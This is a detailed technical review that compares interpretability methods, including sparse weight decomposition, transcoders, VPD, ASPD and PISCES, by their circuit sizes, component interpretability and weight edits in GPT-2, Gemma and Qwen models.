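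The score on each example is a margin $g$, the model's average logit for the correct answers minus its average logit for the wrong ones. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) On training examples, Yan and colleagues rank the units of each replacement by

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; z_i\,\tfrac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\big)\big] ,$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's activation. The product $z_i\,\partial g/\partial z_i$ estimates how much the margin would fall if the activation went to zero.

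Two tests then evaluate the top $k$ units on new examples, for various values of $k$. The sufficiency test keeps these units and holds all the others at their average activation. The necessity test holds the top $k$ units at their average and keeps the others. Suppose the full replacement has an average margin of 4. If keeping 20 units leaves a margin of 3.6, their sufficiency is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. If holding the same 20 at their average leaves a margin of 1, the necessity drop is $4 - 1 = 3$. The size of a circuit is either its number of units or its number of connections, meaning the nonzero entries in its units' read and write vectors.

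On all four tasks, SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with substantially fewer connections than the transcoders or the modified VPD, and it also needed fewer units. The Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B gave similar results for connections on every task except greater-than, whose answers don't fit into a single token for Qwen. Yan and colleagues discuss the two baselines together and don't say which found smaller circuits, so the paper is of limited help in choosing between transcoders and parameter decomposition.

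The match was looser on Qwen3.5-27B. The larger transcoder's loss was 0.0011 higher than SWD's, and the loss of the modified VPD, trained on 200 million tokens, was 0.0023 higher than SWD's. SWD's replacement had a slightly lower loss than the original model. One matrix seems to affect the average loss of a model this large so little that replacements could pass the test even if some copied the matrix less accurately than others.

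Most of the circuit results are plotted as curves, and the accompanying code repository, *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, has the plotted values in data files. The paper gives counts for only one comparison between methods, the number of connections needed to keep full performance on the greater-than task in GPT-2. Dividing each count by the number of connections per unit gives the number of units.

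| | Connections | Connections per unit | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, a quarter of the nonzero entries | 12,303 | 768 on average | about 16 |
| Smaller transcoder | 184,320 | 3,840 | 48 |

The 15-fold difference in connections combines a factor of about 3 from using fewer units and a factor of 5 from using fewer connections per unit. The comparison is also not at matched loss, since this SWD replacement raised the loss about 16 times as much as the transcoder did.

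These counts come from a check that set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages. On GPT-2 the choice made little difference, and SWD still needed fewer connections on all four tasks. It could easily have changed the ranking of the methods. A transcoder latent is usually off, so its average is close to zero and the two treatments are nearly the same. SWD units are on at every token and can have large averages, so holding them at those averages may preserve a contribution that zeroing would remove. The check covered only the single GPT-2 matrix.

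### What a small circuit shows

Counting connections favours a method that builds its units to have few. The count also depends on the residual stream's coordinates, which are usually not meaningful. A latent that writes only the direction for "France" can have 768 output connections. Rotating the residual stream's axes, with the model's weights adjusted to match, would give nearly every SWD unit 768 output connections without changing what it does. Counting connections to neurons is more meaningful because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so a unit that reads fewer neurons is simpler.

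Transcoders can also be built with few connections. The LessWrong post *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a design in which any two latents are either connected or not, so researchers don't need a threshold for ignoring weak connections. The post counts connections between latents, which avoids the problem with coordinates.

Yan and colleagues also tested two exact factorizations of the GPT-2 matrix that use dense vectors: singular value decomposition and a factorization with random perpendicular directions as its write vectors. Both needed more connections than SWD, which confirms that sparse vectors are responsible for much of the saving. But when measured by number of units, both were competitive with SWD on indirect-object identification and, at low necessity levels, on the docstring task. Random directions are not plausible mechanisms of a matrix, so in those cases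 the test doesn't distinguish good parts from arbitrary ones.

A likely reason is that the rest of GPT-2 stays intact. If one matrix hardly matters for a task, almost any circuit inside it will pass the sufficiency test. In one run of SWD fitted without text, keeping three of the 768 units preserved 96.2% of the performance on the docstring task. Measuring the score with all 768 units removed would show how much of that performance depends on the three units.

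Each circuit is also one fixed set of units for all the examples in a task. If a transcoder has a separate latent for each of 20 names and uses one per prompt, its circuit needs all 20, whereas a method with a single broad unit for names needs one. This fairly penalizes feature splitting, but it also penalizes units that are narrow because the network itself treats the cases separately.

The GPT-2 transcoders may also have been undertrained. In the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared, reconstruction became fairly accurate long before the latents settled. Transcoders trained on 2 million tokens could have the same problem even with a low loss. Undertraining is a weaker explanation for the Qwen3.5-27B result, because those transcoders were trained on 67 and 134 million tokens and still needed more connections than SWD.

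There is little evidence on whether people can interpret SWD's units. Yan and colleagues showed six units from a greater-than circuit and had GPT-5.5 label them from the passages where they were most active. Four of the labels involve numbers, quantities or measurements, which suits the task. However, the passages came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and most of the printed excerpts are about lobsters. The paper doesn't score the baselines' units in the same way.

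### Whole layers and whole models

A transcoder normally replaces an entire MLP layer, so copying $W_{\text{out}}$ alone is an unusual use of one. The target is linear, and a transcoder may need two latents where one signed subcomponent would suffice. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues replaced the whole ninth MLP layer of GPT-2. SWD factored both matrices and kept the original neurons between them, while a transcoder with 24,576 latents replaced both the matrices and the neurons. SWD raised the loss by 0.0040, and the transcoder and the modified VPD each raised it by 0.0035.

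SWD often needed fewer connections for the same necessity drop, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and unit counts. SWD's advantage was much smaller than in the single-matrix tests, partly because a transcoder latent for the whole layer has 1,536 connections instead of 3,840. The average SWD unit for $W_{\text{out}}$ also had 1,536 at matched loss. This test better reflects how researchers use transcoders than the single-matrix tests do.

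Keeping the neurons means units can still interact through them. Yan and colleagues took 128 of the strongest units in the layer's first matrix and compared the effect of removing a pair with the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone. The discrepancy averaged 9% of the size of the units' own effects and reached 22% for one pair. Each interaction is modest, but the 128 units form 8,128 pairs. VPD's subcomponents act on shared neurons in the same way. Applying this measurement to them would improve on Bushnaq and colleagues' crude estimate, because it tracks the effect on the layer's output.

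The only test on a complete model does not include transcoders or VPD. Yan and colleagues used SWD to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which gave a loss of 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries on next-token prediction, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse transformer they trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse transformer used 2.9 billion, but the SWD count excludes all the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

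The two models' circuits were similar in size on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On the other two tasks, removing the sparse transformer's chosen units barely lowered its score, or even raised it. The sparse transformer may not have learned those tasks, since Yan and colleagues tested it 58% of the way through its planned training.

The extra training also ties SWD's factors less closely to GPT-2, because it rewards good predictions whether or not each pair of factors still does what the original matrix did. The factors could learn to compensate for one another's errors, as the transcoders trained together on VPD's model did.

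VPD was designed to decompose whole models, so a test like this one would suit it better than replacing a single matrix to within 0.001. Decomposing all of GPT-2 would take a lot of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed a partial method to avoid this problem in large models, and it could be limited to what GPT-2 uses on the four tasks.

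## Methods that learn activation features and weight components together

A full account of a network might need both features and weight components, because a feature describes information in the activations and a weight component describes something a matrix does with information. The tests so far have treated them as alternatives. *Weights Read and Write Features* shows that a transcoder can count as a decomposition of one matrix, and then combines features and weight components.

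Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argue that each approach supplies information the other lacks. An SAE can show that a model represents "Paris" at some point, but not which weights produce or use that representation. A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone don't show which decomposition matches what the matrix does on real text, but activations can narrow the choice.

### One code for two jobs

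Ideally, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai would test every feature against every component. They would remove a component to see which features change, or remove a feature to see which components drop out. They would then reward decompositions in which each component has strong links to only a few features. With 24,576 features and as many components, this would require about 600 million tests at every training step.

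Their shortcut, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), gives each component one feature of its own. At each token it works as follows:

1. An encoder converts the residual stream vector $r$ into a long list of numbers $s$, of which about 32 are above zero.
2. A decoder $d$ rebuilds $r$ from the list, as in an SAE.
3. Each number also acts as a switch. Component $c$ is on when $s_c$ is above zero and off otherwise.
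4. Each component that is on reads the matrix's input $x$ and writes an output, and these outputs have to add up to $Wx$.

Apart from some scaling, training minimises the errors in steps 2 and 4 together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r - d(s)\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert Wx - \sum_{c:\,s_c>0} (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose latent 7 stands for "Paris" and $s_7 = 3$ at some token. The decoder adds three units of the "Paris" direction to its reconstruction of the residual stream. For component 7, $s_7$ determines only whether the component is on. If $v_7 \cdot x = 2$, the component writes $2u_7$, whether $s_7$ is 1, 3 or 10.

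The switch jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a tiny change to the encoder leaves the error in step 4 unchanged, and gradient training can't use that error to improve the encoder. Standard workarounds exist, but the paper doesn't mention one. Without a workaround, ASPD amounts to an ordinary SAE on the residual stream, plus one weight component per latent, trained to reduce the step 4 error when that latent fires.

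For attention output matrices, the encoder reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it. The switches therefore depend partly on the output they help to reproduce, so they are better evidence of what a component writes than of what triggers it.

ASPD uses rank-one components, as VPD does. Unlike VPD, it doesn't require the components to add up to the weights, and it doesn't test during training what happens when inactive components are turned back on.

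### Tests on three matrices

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai decomposed the first MLP input matrix of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix halfway through Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix halfway through Qwen3-8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens, with 24,576 components for GPT-2 and 36,864 for the other two. The baselines were VPD, a version of VPD with an added loss at the matrix's own output, and a transcoder that copies the single matrix. Each cell lists the scores for GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen in that order.

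| Method | Intruder score (chance 0.20) | Same-meaning score (chance 0) | Edit precision relative to a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 | 1.02, 0.30, 0.61 | 3.1, 2.7, 6.7 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54, 0.29, 0.60 | 0.94, 0.27, 0.64 | 3.0, 4.3, 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.31, −0.02, 0.17 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 |
| VPD with an output loss | 0.43, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.45, 0.07, 0.10 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 |

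ASPD's intruder scores are clearly better, but they depend only on when a component is active. ASPD effectively uses an SAE to determine this, and SAE latents tend to have coherent examples. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the read and write vectors, the part of ASPD that decomposes the matrix.

In the intruder test, the transcoder roughly matches ASPD on Qwen but does much worse on Gemma. Its edit ratio is much lower than ASPD's on Qwen but higher on Gemma. The researchers suspect that a matrix in the middle of a layer receives less varied information than the residual stream carries, so an encoder that reads only the matrix's input learns many components that fire on a few unrelated tokens. This explanation fits the Gemma matrix, which takes its input from the layer's neurons, but not the Qwen matrix, which also takes its input from inside a layer and for which the transcoder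 scored 0.60.

The researchers also measured redundancy, because components could each be easy to interpret but all mean the same thing. For pairs of components, they calculated the overlap between the sets of tokens on which each one fires, from 0 (no shared tokens) to 1 (identical sets). VPD's average overlap on Gemma was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD and 0.10 for the transcoder.

The paper's tables don't report how accurately each method reproduces its matrix or how much each raises the model's loss. This is a serious omission, because a method could improve on all the reported measures by reproducing the matrix less accurately. Yan and colleagues matched the loss first in their circuit tests for this reason.

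### Do weight components match SAE features?

The same-meaning score is the most direct published measure of whether weight components and SAE features agree. To calculate it, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output. For each of 200 components, they estimated which SAE latent the component increases most. They showed a language model nine passages on which the component fires and nine on which the latent fires, and asked whether the two sets have the same meaning. A "similar" verdict earned 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "different" 1. They subtracted the score for random pairs from the average, so 0 is chance and 2 is the highest possible score.

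VPD's components agreed with the SAE somewhat more than chance on GPT-2 (0.31 ± 0.11), slightly more than chance on Qwen, and no more than chance on Gemma. The low agreement on Qwen and Gemma probably reflects failed decompositions, so it doesn't show that weights and activations divide up a network differently. VPD's intruder scores on both models are at or near chance, and no latent can match a component whose own examples have nothing in common.

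The GPT-2 result is more informative, but its score may be too low because the test counts a component as firing wherever its causal importance is above zero, and VPD's weakest importances are mostly noise. Repeating the test with a threshold of 0.1 would be easy.

The choice of SAE also favours ASPD and the transcoder, since one would expect two dictionaries of the same design to agree. All three use the same sparsity, the same rule for selecting active latents and the same nested training, and the transcoder also learns to reconstruct the same vectors as the SAE.

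The test should also give low scores to some correct components. Suppose a matrix has one component that carries any capital's features towards the matching country's, as far as a single direction can. It would contribute a little to the latents for France, Italy and Egypt. The test pairs it with only one of these, such as "France", so the judge sees passages about many countries beside passages about one. A low score would then show that the network has a shared operation, which parameter decomposition is meant to find.

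### What the edits measure

In the editing test, the researchers picked a target latent from the separate SAE and found the components with the largest estimated effect on it. They subtracted between one and 50 of these components from the matrix and measured the target's share of the total change in the SAE's latents. The ratio in the table is this share divided by the share for randomly chosen components. When they targeted sets of up to 50 latents at once, ASPD's ratio on Qwen rose to 11.1, compared with 2.0 for the transcoder and 0.8 for VPD.

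The raw shares are much less impressive. On Qwen, with one target, 5.3% of the change falls on the target for ASPD, 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD, so about 95% falls elsewhere even with the best method. ASPD and the transcoder are almost equal by this measure, and ASPD's ratio is higher mainly because deleting random ASPD components is even less precise.

VPD's edits did worse than random edits on Gemma. The selection rule may partly explain this, because it selects components with a large effect on the target and does not account for their other effects. If a decomposition contains many components with broad effects, the rule will tend to select those.

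The test also counts changes only at tokens where a target latent is active, so damage to the rest of the text doesn't affect the score. One would expect ASPD and the transcoder to have trouble there. In the one-weight network from earlier, a transcoder uses one latent for positive inputs and another for negative ones, each worth a weight of 1. Subtracting the positive latent's weight from the real weight leaves 0, which also removes the network's output for negative inputs. VPD's removal requirement is meant to prevent side effects like this, but preventing them doesn't improve VPD's score on this test.

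### Why VPD did well on one model and badly on others

In their own 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as ordinary transcoder latents. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai's results partly agree with this when they apply the same threshold of 0.1. VPD's score on GPT-2 then rises from 0.37 to 0.53, nearly matching the transcoder's 0.54. Its scores on Gemma and Qwen stay near chance, at 0.22 and 0.26, so the remaining disagreement is over the larger models.

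VPD's settings are an obvious possible cause. Bushnaq and colleagues advise users to tune the importance penalty and both learning rates for each new model, and expect these settings to need the most tuning. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai list the same VPD coefficients for all three models. Their importance penalty coefficient is 0.00001, a twentieth of the value Bushnaq and colleagues used on their own model.

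The comparison also gave VPD an unusually large number of subcomponents. GPT-2's MLP input matrix had 24,576, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues gave 3,072 to a matrix of the same shape. They report that VPD works best when given at most about twice as many subcomponents as it ends up using. They also recommend an importance network wider than the model under study, but the importance networks in this comparison were narrower than the models' residual streams.

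However, one attempt to correct the settings didn't help. When the researchers ran VPD with a penalty that adjusts itself until about 32 components are active per token, the intruder score was slightly lower than before, at 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen.

Applying the methods to only one matrix of a deep model may hurt VPD more than the others, because VPD learns from changes in the model's final predictions, and a single matrix among dozens of layers can have little influence on those. ASPD and the transcoder learn from the matrix's own output, where every error is visible. With an output loss, the self-adjusting penalty and the 0.1 threshold together, VPD reached 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. Both scores are low, but the Gemma score is higher than the transcoder's 0.29. The paper's conclusion that VPD can't produce interpretable components on the larger models is stronger than these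 numbers support.

VPD's other requirements also seem to lower the intruder score. When the researchers required the transcoder's parts to add up to the weights, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Random masks reduced it to 0.18 and 0.22, about the level of guessing. Problems like this are expected from the arithmetic of superposition, because the inactive components can add up to far more than the matrix.

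The requirements are meant to make an explanation hold up when other parts of the network change. The comparison doesn't measure that, so these results don't show that the requirements are mistaken. Dropping the masks from VPD made its edits less precise on all three models, but raised some intruder scores and lowered others. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai still think the removal requirement could be valuable, though they doubt that fully removable components can be obtained in practice.

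Yan and colleagues also failed to get VPD working well on single matrices from other models, so two groups outside Goodfire have had this problem. At the least, VPD is hard to apply without its developers' experience. A fairer comparison would train ASPD and the transcoder on the 67-million-parameter model, which already has a public VPD decomposition that VPD's developers had good reason to tune well. If the same-meaning score stayed low there, poor tuning could no longer explain it.

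### A known circuit, component by component

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai also trained ASPD on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small at once, with 6,144 components in each. They used the result to study how GPT-2 handles the indirect-object task, with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had mapped in 2022 which attention heads perform this task and what role each plays. ASPD supplied candidates for the weights that implement each role.

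The circuit must first detect that "John" appears twice, which it does in two ways. In the fourth layer, a head at the second "John" attends to the first. Components that fire on "John" produce this attention, and an output component then writes a signal for a repeated name.

The other way takes two steps. In the fifth layer, a head at "went" attends to the previous token and records that it is a name. In the sixth layer, a head at the second "John" attends to "went" because of that record. When the researchers deleted one query component that fires on names and one key component that fires on tokens following names, this attention pattern disappeared.

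A head in the ninth layer receives both signals. Two of its value components fire on names and pronouns, and fire more strongly when those words are repeated. At the final "to", this head attends to the second "John", and its output suppresses certain names. That output influences a head in the next layer, which attends to "Mary" and copies information from that position to the end of the sentence. A head in the last layer does roughly the reverse and works against the answer.

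Some of the labels passed independent tests. In one, the researchers repeated sequences of 60 random tokens and looked for components that respond more strongly the second time. The component they had linked to the two-step route ranked in the top five among components that take at least a quarter of their read direction from its head.

The decomposition doesn't fully explain the copying step, because it contains no component for "Mary". The strongest component at that name's position fires on words for women, and it makes female names more likely and male names less likely. That could explain why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" over "John", but not why it predicts "Mary" over "Anna", and it couldn't distinguish between two women in the same sentence. The researchers think more components per matrix might produce finer ones. They also found many components labeled "token following a name", only a few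 of which mattered, and they mention feature splitting as a possible cause.

This study shows that ASPD's components can fit a known circuit, but it doesn't show that ASPD would have led the researchers to that circuit, since they started from it and a single prompt. The deletions are the best causal evidence, but the researchers measured their effect on attention patterns and don't report whether GPT-2 still answered "Mary".

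### SAE features as a guide to the weights

A simpler combination uses an existing SAE to decide which weights to change. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) does this to erase a model's knowledge of a subject such as Harry Potter. An MLP layer's output is a sum of its neurons' output vectors (the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$), each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An SAE for MLP outputs can therefore also break down those vectors.

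The method, PISCES, first finds latents whose decoder directions make words about the subject more likely, and a person checks the list. It then finds the neurons whose output vectors strongly activate those latents. For each of these neurons, it sets the latents to negative values, converts the result back into a vector, and replaces the neuron's original output vector with it. PISCES doesn't change any other neurons, because passing a vector through the SAE adds a small reconstruction error.

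On Gemma 2 2B, the edited models kept 14.3% of their original accuracy on questions about the erased subject, compared with 15.0% to 24.5% for four other methods. They kept 84.1% on related subjects, compared with 77.2% for the next best method, so the gain is mostly in precision. In a later test on eight subjects, reported in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), PISCES left Gemma with 6.5% accuracy on open-ended questions, similar to the 8.2% for RMU, an older method. A newer method reached 2.5%.

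PISCES weakens one argument for parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that because a dictionary has a different form from the network, its findings are hard to turn into precise changes to the weights. PISCES makes fairly precise changes using only an SAE. However, it edits the easiest matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, which writes directly into the space in which the SAE's latents are defined. It changes what neurons write but cannot change when they fire.

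### Edits made through weight components

Vigouroux and Sharkey also want to edit models without decomposing them completely, but they work from the weights. They train on both target text and ordinary text. On the target text, a small set of subcomponents has to produce the right predictions while an adversary removes any amount of the remainder of each weight matrix. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on. Any mechanism that the target text doesn't need ends up in the remainder and doesn't have to be explained.

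When targeted at CSS, the code that styles web pages, the method found 1,638 subcomponents in the 67-million-parameter model, using about 7% of the compute of the full VPD decomposition. A model made of only these subcomponents predicted CSS roughly as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

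Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the subcomponents of a 12-layer model that were specific to completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The model lost both completions, and its other predictions barely changed. They then swapped the write vectors of matching subcomponents, and the model began to complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The swap is better evidence than the removal because the subcomponents were trained to be removable but not to be interchangeable. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that short memorised phrases are an easy case and that facts about the world will probably be harder to edit.

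This method needs someone to choose the target text, and an SAE could help. Researchers could collect the passages on which a latent fires and decompose the model on those passages alone. The weights would then show how the model handles the subject that the activations identify. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

The emoticon edit by Bushnaq and colleagues also redirects a write vector. They kept the read vector of one emoticon subcomponent $c$ and pointed its write vector along $\hat u_o$, the direction that makes the model predict "o":

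$$W' = W - (U_c + \alpha\,\hat u_o)\,V_c^\top .$$

The first term in the brackets removes the old write vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new one. The minus sign cancels the sign of $V_c \cdot x$, which happens to be negative on emoticons.

The small trained adapters that did less damage than this edit still depended on VPD, because the researchers had found the 947 training examples by looking for tokens where the subcomponent was important. Emoticons are awkward to collect by searching for characters such as ":" and "=", which have many other uses. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which training chooses the edit but has to use the read or write vectors of particular subcomponents. That might combine an adapter's precision with an edit people can understand.

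### Rivals or complements

In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, who helped to develop parameter decomposition, said that SAEs find the variables in a network's algorithm and parameter decomposition finds the computations. Sharkey puts the computations first, because they determine which variables the network uses. For example, researchers might find one group of activations for cats in one position and another group for cats in a second position. If the network then treats them all simply as cats, position isn't a variable the network uses, even if it shows up clearly in the activations. An SAE alone can't show whether the network uses position, because it analyses only the activations.

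Sharkey's other main example is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A model could find the next day with one rotation that works for all seven. An SAE might find a separate latent for the day after Tuesday, the day after Wednesday and so on. Sharkey acknowledges that a model may need both, since some tasks concern a particular day and others the whole cycle. The interview also covers work at Anthropic that uses mixtures of linear transforms to look for such operations without decomposing the weights, so the two approaches are not entirely separate.

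Bushnaq and colleagues take much the same position in the VPD paper. They credit transcoders and similar methods with significant advances in understanding what networks represent, but they object to using them to explain how networks compute. They do regard the approaches as rivals for explaining computation.

Dictionary researchers have mostly responded to criticism by improving dictionaries, and few have argued directly against parameter decomposition. Olah's penalty on mismatched Jacobians and the Matryoshka SAE's nested groups each address a specific complaint. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that PISCES succeeds when the SAE has coherent latents for the subject, and they expect better SAEs to improve it. Relying on better dictionaries is reasonable for finding or removing a subject, but harder to defend for shared operations, because a sparser or more accurate dictionary would still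 list them separately for each input.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai make the most explicit case for using both activation features and weight components, which they call complementary views. But ASPD assumes that each weight component belongs to one activation feature, which Goodfire's researchers reject. When a matrix applies one operation to a whole space, this assumption pushes ASPD toward returning a component for every feature in that space, as a transcoder does. It also makes it hard for ASPD to represent something like the query subcomponent that VPD found to be important on 97% of tokens, since no sparse feature is active that often. ASPD's original objective was more flexible because it let a component have links to several features. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai dropped it only because it required too much computation. A way to estimate those links with less computation would allow a better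 test of whether weight components and activation features fit together.
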